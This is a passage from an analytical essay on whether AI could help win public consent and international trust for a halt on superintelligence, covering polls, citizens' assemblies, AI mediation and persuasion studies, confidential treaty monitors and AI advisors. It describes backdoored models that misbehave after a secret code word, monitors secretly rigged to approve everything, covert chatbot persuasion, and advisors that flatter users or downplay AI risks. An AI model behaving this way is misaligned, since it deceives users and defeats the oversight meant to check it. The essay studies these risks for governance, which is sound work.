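Some philosophers give good results more weight than Estlund does. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when people act on the reasons they already have more successfully by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. On this view, people can rely on an authority's record without understanding its reasoning. Instrumentalists go further and hold that institutions are legitimate to the extent that they produce just outcomes. If they are right, good enough advice might carry authority.

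In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with power over one limited field, such as checking compliance with treaties. The system tries to do its job, people can suspend or replace it, and they must regularly renew its mandate. Rost tests it against six conditions drawn from political theory and AI safety and finds that it fails four, for reasons that would apply to any version of the scheme.

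Better institutional design might fix two of the failures. If a single system broke, everything that depended on it could fail, but several systems could check one another. A system's powers would also tend to grow, because legislatures would keep giving it more work if it did the work well. Independent courts might be able to enforce limits on those powers.

Rost thinks the other two failures need new political theory. One concerns public reason, John Rawls's requirement that those in power justify what they do with reasons that citizens can assess and could reasonably accept. Better tools may solve the problem if engineers merely lack the means to read an AI's reasoning, but no tool or committee will help if the reasoning is beyond human minds even when fully visible.

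The other concerns domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Citizens can usually reduce an institution's power over them by changing its rules or replacing its officials. Rost argues that this remedy fails when the power comes from a permanent gap in ability, because the people who are supposed to overrule the AI can't tell when they should.

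The same gap weakens the appeal to results. Citizens who rely on an AI's record must be able to judge that record independently, but a far more capable system could anticipate and shape the measures they use. Checks that normally back one another up would also start to fail together. Suppose an institution faces three checks, each of which catches 70% of serious abuses. If they fail independently, an abuse escapes all three 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. If they always fail together because they depend on the same overseers understanding what the institution is doing, an abuse escapes 30% of the time.

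Rost's argument about public reason is less convincing than the one about domination, because a solution that is hard to find can be easy to check. Most people can check a finished sudoku they couldn't have solved. The case for the joint halt is that both sides are close to building something neither can control, and that inspectors could detect cheating. Voters could follow that argument even if no human could have written the plan. They would have more trouble with a policy whose benefits depended on thousands of small effects that only the AI could trace.

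Rost also considers the objection that criteria taken from democratic theory were bound to reject rule by a superhuman AI. Rost replies that the same criteria give mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks. This shows that the criteria can distinguish between human institutions, but it doesn't show that any AI could meet them.

An advisor with no formal power avoids most of these problems at first. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit another crime, but not to let its score determine a sentence. Rost thinks this limit is easy to keep only while judges can still assess the advice. A head of government who cannot evaluate an AI advisor, and who has done well by following its advice, may in practice stop making the decisions.

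The head of government in the opening example might not need special permission from the public. Voters elected the government to conduct foreign policy, and most treaties never go to a referendum. If the legislature gives whatever approval the constitution requires, a halt could be legitimate in the normative sense even if most voters had never heard of the idea. This is a serious objection to the claim that public consent must come first. The government would still need enough public acceptance for the halt to survive its early drawbacks and the next election.

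### "Strong public buy-in"

The Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, would give the public a more direct role. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, reports in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that the signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable.

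The Statement does not define the public, set a level of support or name anyone to judge whether developers have reached it. The number of signatures can't establish public support, because people who sign a petition are self-selected. The Future of Life Institute's counter has shown 71,390 signatures, and Rost later reported more than 133,000, or fewer than two for every 100,000 people worldwide.

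Suppose a government defined buy-in as 60% support in a national poll with a margin of error of 2.9 points. If true support was 58%, each poll would have about a 9% chance of showing 60% or more. A company that paid for a new poll every month would have a roughly two in three chance (1 − 0.91¹²) of passing at least once within a year. Requiring three passes in a row would make a lucky result very unlikely, but it wouldn't show that respondents knew what they were accepting.

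If buy-in means informed and lasting acceptance, supporters of superintelligence should have to show that people still approve after hearing a fair account of the dangers, and that their approval lasts a year or more. People should also express that approval in a vote where they could have refused. Deciding who should vote is harder. A system built in California could harm people in Kenya who have no say in American elections, but a rule that required every country to agree would let a single government block the system forever.

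The Statement makes public support a condition for lifting the ban but not for imposing it. Its defenders could reply that a surgeon needs consent to operate but not to leave a patient alone. This comparison works if superintelligence is mainly a danger that companies impose on everyone else. It works less well for someone with a fatal disease that superintelligence might cure, since the ban would take away that chance without their consent. The organisers do have some evidence of public support. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in their own polling, 64% agreed with their position and 5% supported the status quo.

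### What people tell pollsters

Independent polls also find that Americans are worried. AP-NORC, a joint research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, and 64% said that AI in the United States was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

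Wording can change such results a good deal, so Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. He left out polls of volunteer online panels because these can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 appeared to agree that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

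| Poll | Adults interviewed in 2026 | Question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 3,488 in June | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac | 1,397 in March | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% | 34% |

The questions are paraphrased. Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. That probably explains much of the difference between 9% and 34%, although the questions were also about different things. More people were negative than positive in all five surveys.

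Another Quinnipiac poll, in September, asked: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% said they were somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. But someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about what AI "could potentially" do, so the question doesn't measure how likely people think the danger is or what they would give up to avoid it.

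The public can only consent to a specific proposal. Suppose that 64 of 100 voters think AI is moving too fast. Of these, 24 want a halt, 20 want a licensing system and 20 want companies to pay for any harm they cause. If each group prefers the present situation to the other groups' proposals, every proposal loses heavily, even though most voters want a slower pace.

People can also want things that are hard to combine. About half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to promote technological innovation, and 64% thought AI was moving too fast. At least about 14% (64 + 50 − 100) must therefore have held both views, and the true share could be much higher. These views can be consistent, since the same person may want more medical research and fewer chatbots. A government therefore can't assume that people who hold both views support a general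 halt.

It would also have to persuade people to trust whoever ran the halt. In the same poll, 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job with AI, a larger share than chose either the Democrats or the Republicans.

American worry about AI is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) finds that across 32 countries, the share of people who say AI makes them excited is almost equal to the share who say it makes them nervous, and many say both. People in Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited about products and services that use AI, while Europeans and North Americans tend to be more nervous. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries. Governments that wanted an international halt would therefore have to win over many people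 who like what AI has done for them so far.

Ipsos also found that attitudes had changed little since a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared. Yet AI improved enormously over the next three years. This suggests that public opinion doesn't follow technical progress closely but can move quickly after an event that everyone notices.

### Asking people after they have studied the question

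Citizens' assemblies are meant to show what people would think if they had time to learn about a subject and discuss it. Organisers choose members partly by lot, so that the group resembles the wider population, and experts brief the members before they make recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar, but participants answer the same questions before and after their discussions and don't have to agree on anything.

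One assembly on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland for four days in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers, a research centre and the University of Geneva, wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 completed a survey, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend. The organisers drew 40 members from these 177, adjusting the odds to balance age, sex, education and politics.

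The 40 members agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, support for people changing careers, and labels for human-made work. They also opposed letting AI make decisions in their place, and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". This view is close to Estlund's distinction between an expert and a boss.

Only about 2.5% of the people invited were willing to give up two weekends, and they may have differed from everyone else in ways that the organisers couldn't correct. The survey taken before the assembly covered a much larger group, so comparing its results with the proposals can't show how far the 40 members changed their minds. The members addressed their proposals to politicians and society in general, and neither had promised to adopt them.

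Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a larger exercise in the same month, with 503 people in the United States and India. They discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, in a forum that involved Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medicine and finance. During the discussions they were more open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring people to approve an action before the agent completed it.

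The lab announced this result without saying how many people had changed their minds. Executives from Cohere and Meta praised the forum, but their published comments didn't mention any product they would change because of it. The participants advised companies on how agents should behave, but had no power to stop the companies from building them. The forum may well lead to better products, but it couldn't have given the companies public consent.

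A month earlier, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had held a deliberative poll about Colorado's law on AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, and that the lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people.

A control group is useful because opinions can change for other reasons, such as a scandal in the news. The effect of deliberation is

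(change among participants) − (change in the control group).

If support for a rule rose from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 55% in the control group, deliberation would account for 7 of the 12 points. But comparing the two groups only afterwards would leave a margin of error of about 9 points nationally and 18 in Colorado. Measuring the same people twice can reduce the error, though with 52 participants only a large change would be detectable.

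*Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that when more participants in a discussion expressed support for a proposal, group opinion tended to move towards it afterwards. The link was stronger when speakers gave better reasons, but not when they made new arguments. This is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes that an AI advisor will win consent with a new argument. People may need to hear a familiar argument explained well by somebody they are sitting with.

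Several people want assemblies to have a bigger role. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report. The committee's vice-chair repeated the call in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*). Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), published eleven days after Amodei's September essay, proposes a global assembly, independent of AI companies and governments, that could slow development.

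Such an assembly would face a version of Estlund's question. Its members might be well informed and resemble the world's population, but they would be selected by lottery, and nobody would have chosen them as delegates. Independence from governments could make people trust them more, but it would also leave them unable to enforce their decisions. They might be better at setting rules in advance than at managing an emergency. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies can develop norms about safety and responsibility but are badly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, partly because sharing the details with them could be dangerous.

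### Ireland's assembly and England's medical records

Ireland has shown how an assembly can lead to public consent. The country's constitution had effectively banned abortion since 1983, and politicians were reluctant to reopen the subject. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge, who spent five weekends on abortion. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted said that abortion should be available for any reason, at least in early pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then studied the assembly's recommendations and supported most of them. In a referendum in May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban, and abortion services began the following January.

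The assembly's 99 citizens gave advice, parliament decided what to put to a referendum, and the voters consented. Nobody had to accept the assembly's authority, because everyone could vote against its proposals.

The assembly may have influenced politicians more than voters. Public opinion had been shifting for years, particularly after Savita Halappanavar died in 2012 when a hospital refused her an abortion during a miscarriage. In an exit poll by the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. Referendums that follow an assembly can also fail. In March 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes on family and care that followed from a later assembly, although the government had altered some of that assembly's recommendations.

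Members spent only about ten days discussing abortion, but the referendum came 18 months after their first weekend on the subject. Faster thinking would have saved little of that time, as with the hypothetical accord between rivals. A government could hold a referendum much sooner if it had to, but the Irish had argued publicly about abortion for 35 years before they voted, and the public has not debated superintelligence for nearly that long.

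England's care.data scheme went wrong even though the government had the legal power to carry it out. The National Health Service planned to collect records from family doctors in a central database for research and planning. A law passed in 2012 allowed this without asking each patient. In January 2014 the NHS began sending leaflets to about 26 million households, but the leaflets didn't mention care.data by name or include an opt-out form. In a BBC poll the next month, fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving one.

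Doctors and privacy campaigners objected, and newspapers reported that an NHS body had earlier supplied hospital records to a society of actuaries. The health service paused the scheme in February 2014 and abandoned it in July 2016. Pam Carter, Graeme Laurie and Mary Dixon-Woods argued in 2015 that legal authority had not been enough, because the scheme lacked a "social licence", meaning public acceptance beyond what the law requires. The government tried a similar scheme in 2021 but postponed it after more than a million people opted out in one month.

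Many researchers thought the database would save lives, and they may have been right. An AI advisor could have written a better leaflet and might have warned officials about the missing form, but it could not have undone the earlier sale of hospital records. The officials' worst mistake was to make the decision first and then treat telling people about it as consent. The government in the opening example would be doing the same.

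People sometimes accept drastic measures quickly. When Britain's prime minister announced a lockdown on 23 March 2020, a YouGov poll the next day found that 93% supported it. Almost nobody had discussed the idea three months earlier, but hospitals in Italy were already full, and people could see what the lockdown was meant to prevent. A halt to AI development might win support just as fast after an AI disaster, but a government that wanted to act before one would find support much harder to win. Support also has to last, and trust in government may have affected how well people followed the rules later in the pandemic.

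### Whether early campaigning divides the public

Starting early also carries a risk, because a campaign that makes AI a major political issue may lead voters to take their opinions from their party. A policy that both sides might have accepted could then have the support of only one.

Suppose two parties are the same size and 60% of each supports a halt. After a campaign, support rises to 80% in one party and falls to 40% in the other. The campaigners may not notice the harm, because national polls still show 60%. A treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the United States Senate, and senators from the second party now have good reason to vote against it.

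Opinion on AI in the United States appears to be dividing by party. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reported that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. A year later, according to Roser, the figures were 56% and 49%. The gap is wider on other questions. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

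The Washington Times (2026) reported that Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024 and very different ones two years later, after a new Republican administration had embraced the industry. Democrats may have turned against the companies because Trump supported them, and perhaps would have done so without any campaigns for AI safety.

Republicans and Democrats agree on some questions about AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that two-thirds of the 1,330 adult citizens surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center said the government had done too little to control AI, with almost no difference between the parties. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, gave high priority to keeping AI under human control. Both findings concern general aims rather than a particular law.

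Climate change is the precedent that campaigners worry about. In the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only around four in ten Republicans did. Some people blame this partisan split on the prominence of Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, and others on companies that paid to cast doubt on the science. The two causes are hard to separate because the companies were partly responding to the campaigners.

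The parties could still split over AI if safety campaigners waited, because companies and politicians will keep talking about it anyway. But campaigners can choose what to ask for and who asks for it. Neither party would have an obvious reason to oppose a 90-day emergency halt that had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor and required a vote to extend. Campaigners could also track support separately in each party. If it rose in one and fell in the other, they would know the campaign was in trouble long before a crisis.

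## What AI can do to build trust and agreement

The AI advisor in the opening example only writes a plan, which isn't enough. A more capable system might also do much of the remaining work. It could mediate between the two governments, talk to millions of voters individually, inspect the rival's data centres without revealing their secrets, and advise the rival's leaders. If it could do all this in a few weeks, years of early work on channels, coalitions and public consent would be largely unnecessary. Researchers have tested AI mediation and persuasion on thousands of people, but AI inspectors and trusted AI advisors to governments are mostly proposals.

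### Mediation

The best-known experiments come from Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would come to agree if they debated under ideal conditions. The system works like a human mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept.

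About five people each privately write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the top drafts. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system then produces a revised version in the same way. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

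The simulated election favours compromise. Suppose two people want to lower the voting age, two want to keep it, and one wants a trial in local elections. If the trial is everyone else's second choice, it beats either alternative by three votes to two, although only one person ranked it first.

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, they randomly picked one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator and offered a bonus for statements that the group liked best. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, but the machine took seconds rather than several minutes.

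The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the share of members on one side of a question minus the share on the other, and it rose by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have caused the increase. Views converged in a similar way when a human mediator wrote the better statement, so the benefit may come from this style of mediation, whether a person or an AI does it.

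Later results are less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide real donations among charities after five-minute online discussions. Neither of the two AI facilitators they tested significantly increased agreement compared with unaided discussion. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants trusted the process more in the conditions where this happened. A suspicious government would worry about a mediator that could influence the outcome while participants trusted the process more.

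The Habermas Machine may have done better because its designers had trained it for the job and its users had time to write. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper explores having AI representatives deliberate for them. Since only someone you have chosen can consent on your behalf, people would have to appoint these representatives before a crisis.

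Some critics object to making agreement the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), they argue that it is not enough for people to approve of a group statement; they must also be able to trace and contest how the system represented them. This matters in diplomacy, where an official may have to explain to a parliament why one word replaced another.

AI mediation has also helped people on opposite sides of a war. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes work with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. The participants produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of those on each side supported. But they were already working for peace, and the project's partner, the Alliance for Middle East Peace, already had links to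 both communities. The software found what they agreed on much faster than a series of conferences could have, but it probably would not have been enough to get two hostile cabinets to take part.

Forethought thinks automated negotiation is most promising where there are too many possible compromises for people to search by hand, as in a treaty between two governments that covers dozens of linked issues. AI could do much of the drafting and speed up the search for terms. Both governments would still have to accept the AI mediator and send people with the authority to make promises.

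### Persuasion

Voters who suspect they are being deceived may be easier to convince than politicians expect. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with an AI model. One short conversation reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model could respond to the specific evidence each person found convincing. A fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found none false.

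Political persuasion by AI has been less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when told to provide plenty of facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

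In those most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. An honest government might therefore lose little persuasive power by insisting on accuracy. It would also have to keep making its case, because only 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to one model, GPT-4o, remained after a month. If the same share of the 15.9-point effect lasted, about six points would be left.

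A conversation with a chatbot can persuade only the people who take part in it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some voters' chatbots secretly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about one percentage point. At the end, some of the other participants had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds, which moved support by 21 points.

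The secret version had few chances to persuade people, because four in ten of its users never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. The researchers supplied the audience for the open version. If a government's chatbot changed 21 votes in every 100 conversations but only one voter in twenty talked to it, national support would rise by about one percentage point.

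A crisis could give chatbots a much larger audience. If half the voters asked a chatbot about the halt on the day the government announced it, and the 21-point effect held, support could change by about ten points almost overnight. This seriously challenges the claim that public acceptance takes years. But the experiment used an issue on which few people had firm views, and voters who already suspected a trick might be harder to persuade.

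Persuading the public is different from obtaining its consent, because support that depends on who spoke to voters last is neither informed nor lasting. The chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment argued against whatever each person believed, and it moved people in both directions. In the open conversations, it moved supporters of basic income nearly twice as far as opponents. A government could use such a system to raise support for a halt from 45% to 55%, and a company that wanted to keep going could use the same system to lower it again.

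Anyone who asks for consent has to accept a refusal. A persuasive AI system responds to "no" with another argument, and a government that keeps trying until people say "yes" hasn't really asked for their consent. AI could still help people decide by explaining the halt in everyday language, presenting the best case against it, and answering questions at any hour. This would replace many leaflets and town-hall meetings. But voters would still need a way to say no, and politicians would have to decide what counts as a yes before they saw the result.

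### Telling people that it is a machine

A government seeking informed consent should tell voters when they are talking to an AI, though disclosure seems to have little effect on how persuasive an argument is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an expert AI had written the message, others were led to believe a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

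*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points without an AI label and by 13.1 points with one, although 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it. But people changed their views less when they learned that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. An honest government would also have to disclose that intent, so the most impressive results above may overstate what it could achieve.

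Whether a reply is labelled as human or AI matters more when people want sympathy. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes nine studies by Rubin and colleagues in which 6,282 participants found identical AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people given a choice still prefer a human, even though they rate the AI's replies higher.

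People may also object to a machine running a decision process. In a survey experiment, 1,850 Germans read descriptions of otherwise identical public discussions and were less willing to join when AI would do the organisers' work. Parisi and colleagues' participants preferred AI facilitators once they had tried them, so some of this reluctance may disappear with experience. But those participants had signed up for paid online research, and people who dislike the idea of AI facilitation may never try it.

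A voter may therefore accept an argument from an AI but still want a person to listen to her complaint. Rival leaders could likewise accept an AI's arguments but still want assurances from a person, since an AI has no office to lose if its assurances prove false.

### An inspector that keeps secrets

Two governments might be willing to prove that they are keeping an agreement but unwilling to show each other how their AI works. Forethought suggests confidential monitoring, in which an AI intermediary examines sensitive information and reveals only what the agreement requires.

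Suppose a treaty limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a single model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which a government first declares what its large data centres are doing. A verifier then checks that the declared activities account for all the computing power and that each activity is allowed. Other governments decide what to do about a breach, much as they do when the International Atomic Energy Agency refers a suspected violation to them. A confidential monitor could do the checking on a sealed machine inside the data centre, where it would read the records and send out only the word "compliant" or "non-compliant".

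Automated research could make inspection easier, because AI systems can leave a more complete record of their work than human scientists do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests storing logs of everything that AI systems do and observe when they work on chips or algorithms, and giving a trusted verifier access to the logs. The paper also proposes interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, who could reveal an undeclared laboratory.

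If governments use an AI as an inspector, someone has to assure the government under inspection that the AI won't leak secrets, and assure the other government that nobody has tampered with it. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem earlier. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment that could measure secret weapons material but show inspectors only whether the material passed a test. They made good technical progress, but the two governments never put the system into use.

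In the odds formula for trust, doubt about the inspector limits how much its reports can shift the odds. Suppose the inspector reports "compliant" 95% of the time when a rival government complies and 5% of the time when it cheats. A "compliant" report then multiplies the odds that the rival is complying by 19, which raises a probability of 0.2 to about 0.83.

If there is a 20% chance that a cheating rival has secretly made the monitor approve everything, a cheat would receive a good report 24% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05). A good report then multiplies the odds that the rival is complying by only about four, which raises the probability to about 0.5. Even if the monitor otherwise never made mistakes, a good report could multiply the odds by at most five (1/0.2). Repeating the inspection wouldn't remove this limit, because a monitor that a rival controls would approve every time.

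In a 2024 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios about advanced AI, compared the problem to buying commercial software from a rival country. Security agencies can search the program for hidden weaknesses, but they cannot be sure they will find them all. Similarly, an AI model might behave perfectly until it received a secret code word. Handing over the training data and a full history of the project would help, though people have managed to hide weaknesses even in software whose code anyone can read.

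Shulman thinks a country with weaker AI could still get useful answers from a rival's more capable model. Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, as with a sudoku, so the weaker country's AI could cross-examine the stronger one under strict rules about evidence and consistency. He also recommends that people each side trusts help create, train or audit the model. This would work best if they began early enough to watch the builders make their choices.

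AI could replace many of the people who read records, and it could check a data centre continuously, whereas human inspectors might visit twice a year. Evidence of compliance would then arrive sooner, but the two countries would still have to agree on what the treaty forbids and trust the monitor. Their engineers could start building that trust now, perhaps by making a monitor for something unimportant and inviting each other to break it.

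### Advisors with a record

Suppose the rival in the opening example has its own AI advisor, built by its own engineers, which has already recommended the same halt. The rival's leaders would no longer need to believe the foreign government's account of the danger, and they might even make the call themselves. This possibility is, or should be, the biggest worry for supporters of early preparation.

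Shulman expects AI systems trained to predict events accurately to give much the same answers whoever builds them, just as geologists of different religions agree about the age of rocks. Left-wing and right-wing parties could each train a model, check how it reasons, and ask it about a disputed policy. If both models gave the same answer, it would be an obvious one for the parties to agree on. Shulman thinks this could work even if some people ignored the forecasts. Leaders want advice that works, and he argues that even 5% of voters could have an enormous effect if they switched parties because of accurate forecasts.

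He uses the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. A local official who feared for his career could have reported the outbreak and pointed to the AI's advice if his superiors complained. A president who wanted vaccines before an election could have learned which committee was about to delay them. Politicians could have defended unpopular choices by citing a forecast the public already trusted.

Ben Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* applies the idea to the intelligence explosion. He suggests that if AI advisors reason well and people have good grounds to trust them, citizens all over the world might learn that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion threatens them and that everyone else's advisor is giving the same warning. Each person could then oppose it knowing that others would too, as with the conditional pledge among the 100 researchers. Governments might likewise see that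 they would all gain from restraint and get advice on how to verify it.

This would help governments that cheat only because they expect each other to cheat, as in the game of trust, since good advice could show them that a deal is possible. But advisors would not change the preferences of a government that would rather cheat anyway. An honest advisor might tell that government's rival about this preference, and the rival could then learn that no deal is possible.

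A good record is also slow to establish where it matters most. Suppose that one advisor is right 90% of the time and an ordinary expert 80%. The advisor is only about twice as likely as the expert to get exactly 18 of 20 independent forecasts right, but about 39 times as likely to get exactly 90 of 100 right. An AI can make 100 forecasts about prices or football matches in a day, but crises between nuclear powers are much rarer, and Shulman acknowledges that there is only one world history to learn from. He would train models on events up to a certain date and test them on what came next, which helps if the answers haven't leaked into the training data.

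People may not welcome accurate advice either. Shulman hopes that AIs built by conservatives and by progressives will each tell their own side unexpected truths. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots that took positions people didn't expect from their political side reduced polarisation. But they also lowered people's trust in AI, compared with a chatbot from the user's own side that agreed. An AI advisor might therefore lose trust each time it said something useful. Shulman says that people prefer news that confirms their views, and that AI will make public understanding either much better or much worse, though his best guess is that it will be better.

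Goldhaber worries that AI advisors might flatter their users, that companies might train them to play down the dangers of AI, and that it might be impossible to tell a truthful system from one that only claims to be. His follow-up, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, adds that different groups may listen to different models. If one government's advisor recommends caution and another's recommends racing, the cautious government can no longer count on the other to cooperate.

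Trust in an AI advisor is a social asset, and like other social assets it takes time to build. Velez and colleagues paid people to use their chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began, and average trust rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Trust can probably fall faster than it rises. Earlier forecasting research found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

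An intelligence explosion would make this harder because developers would replace their models so quickly that any model with a five-year record would be long out of date, and its successor might reason differently. People would have to trust something that lasts longer, such as an independent body that tests every new model in the same way. Goldhaber agrees that trust depends on evaluations, audits and shared institutions, which people have to set up.

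AI could take over much of the analysis that human advisors do now and quickly show two governments that they have a common interest, but it would have to earn the trust of both. Forethought proposes asking decision-makers early for informal commitments to consider AI advice on big strategic questions, and building a reputation for reliable work before the stakes are high. A foreign ministry could begin by asking an AI advisor to predict how a rival will respond to next month's trade proposal, and recording whether the prediction was right.

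## Whether relationships and agreements last until they are needed

General Milley and General Li had known each other for years, which may have helped in the scare of 2020. By October 2023 both had left their posts, and anyone counting on their relationship for the next crisis would have had to start again with their successors.

Analysis becomes obsolete when AI can redo it, while relationships lose their value when people retire, governments lose elections, or power moves to people with whom no one has built ties. That last risk is easy to overlook because the original contacts may still be in office and responsive. For example, the unofficial US–China dialogue had worked in security circles, but the Treasury led the 2026 talks. The obsolescence objection therefore applies to social preparation too, which could fare worse than analysis if relationships decay fast enough.

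### A rough comparison with analysis

One simple way to compare the two is to say that the value of anything built early is

chance it survives × chance it is needed × share that nobody could produce on the spot.

The numbers in this example are illustrative guesses. Suppose a relationship between officials in two capitals has a 20% chance of ending each year. The chance that it lasts four years is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance it will be needed, and that officials with an AI advisor could improvise 30% of what it provides but could not replace the other 70%. A policy paper on the same subject has a 90% chance of still being relevant in four years, but the AI advisor could reproduce 90% of it.

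| | Survives | Needed | Irreplaceable | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Analysis | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.045 |

The relationship is worth about three times as much as the written agreement, even though it will probably have ended by the time it is needed. This result is fairly robust to faster decay, since the relationship would have to decay by about 40% a year before the agreement was worth as much. It is more sensitive to the irreplaceable share, and reverses if that share falls below about 0.22. The share could easily be that low for a relationship with someone who would have taken the call anyway because both governments feared the same accident.

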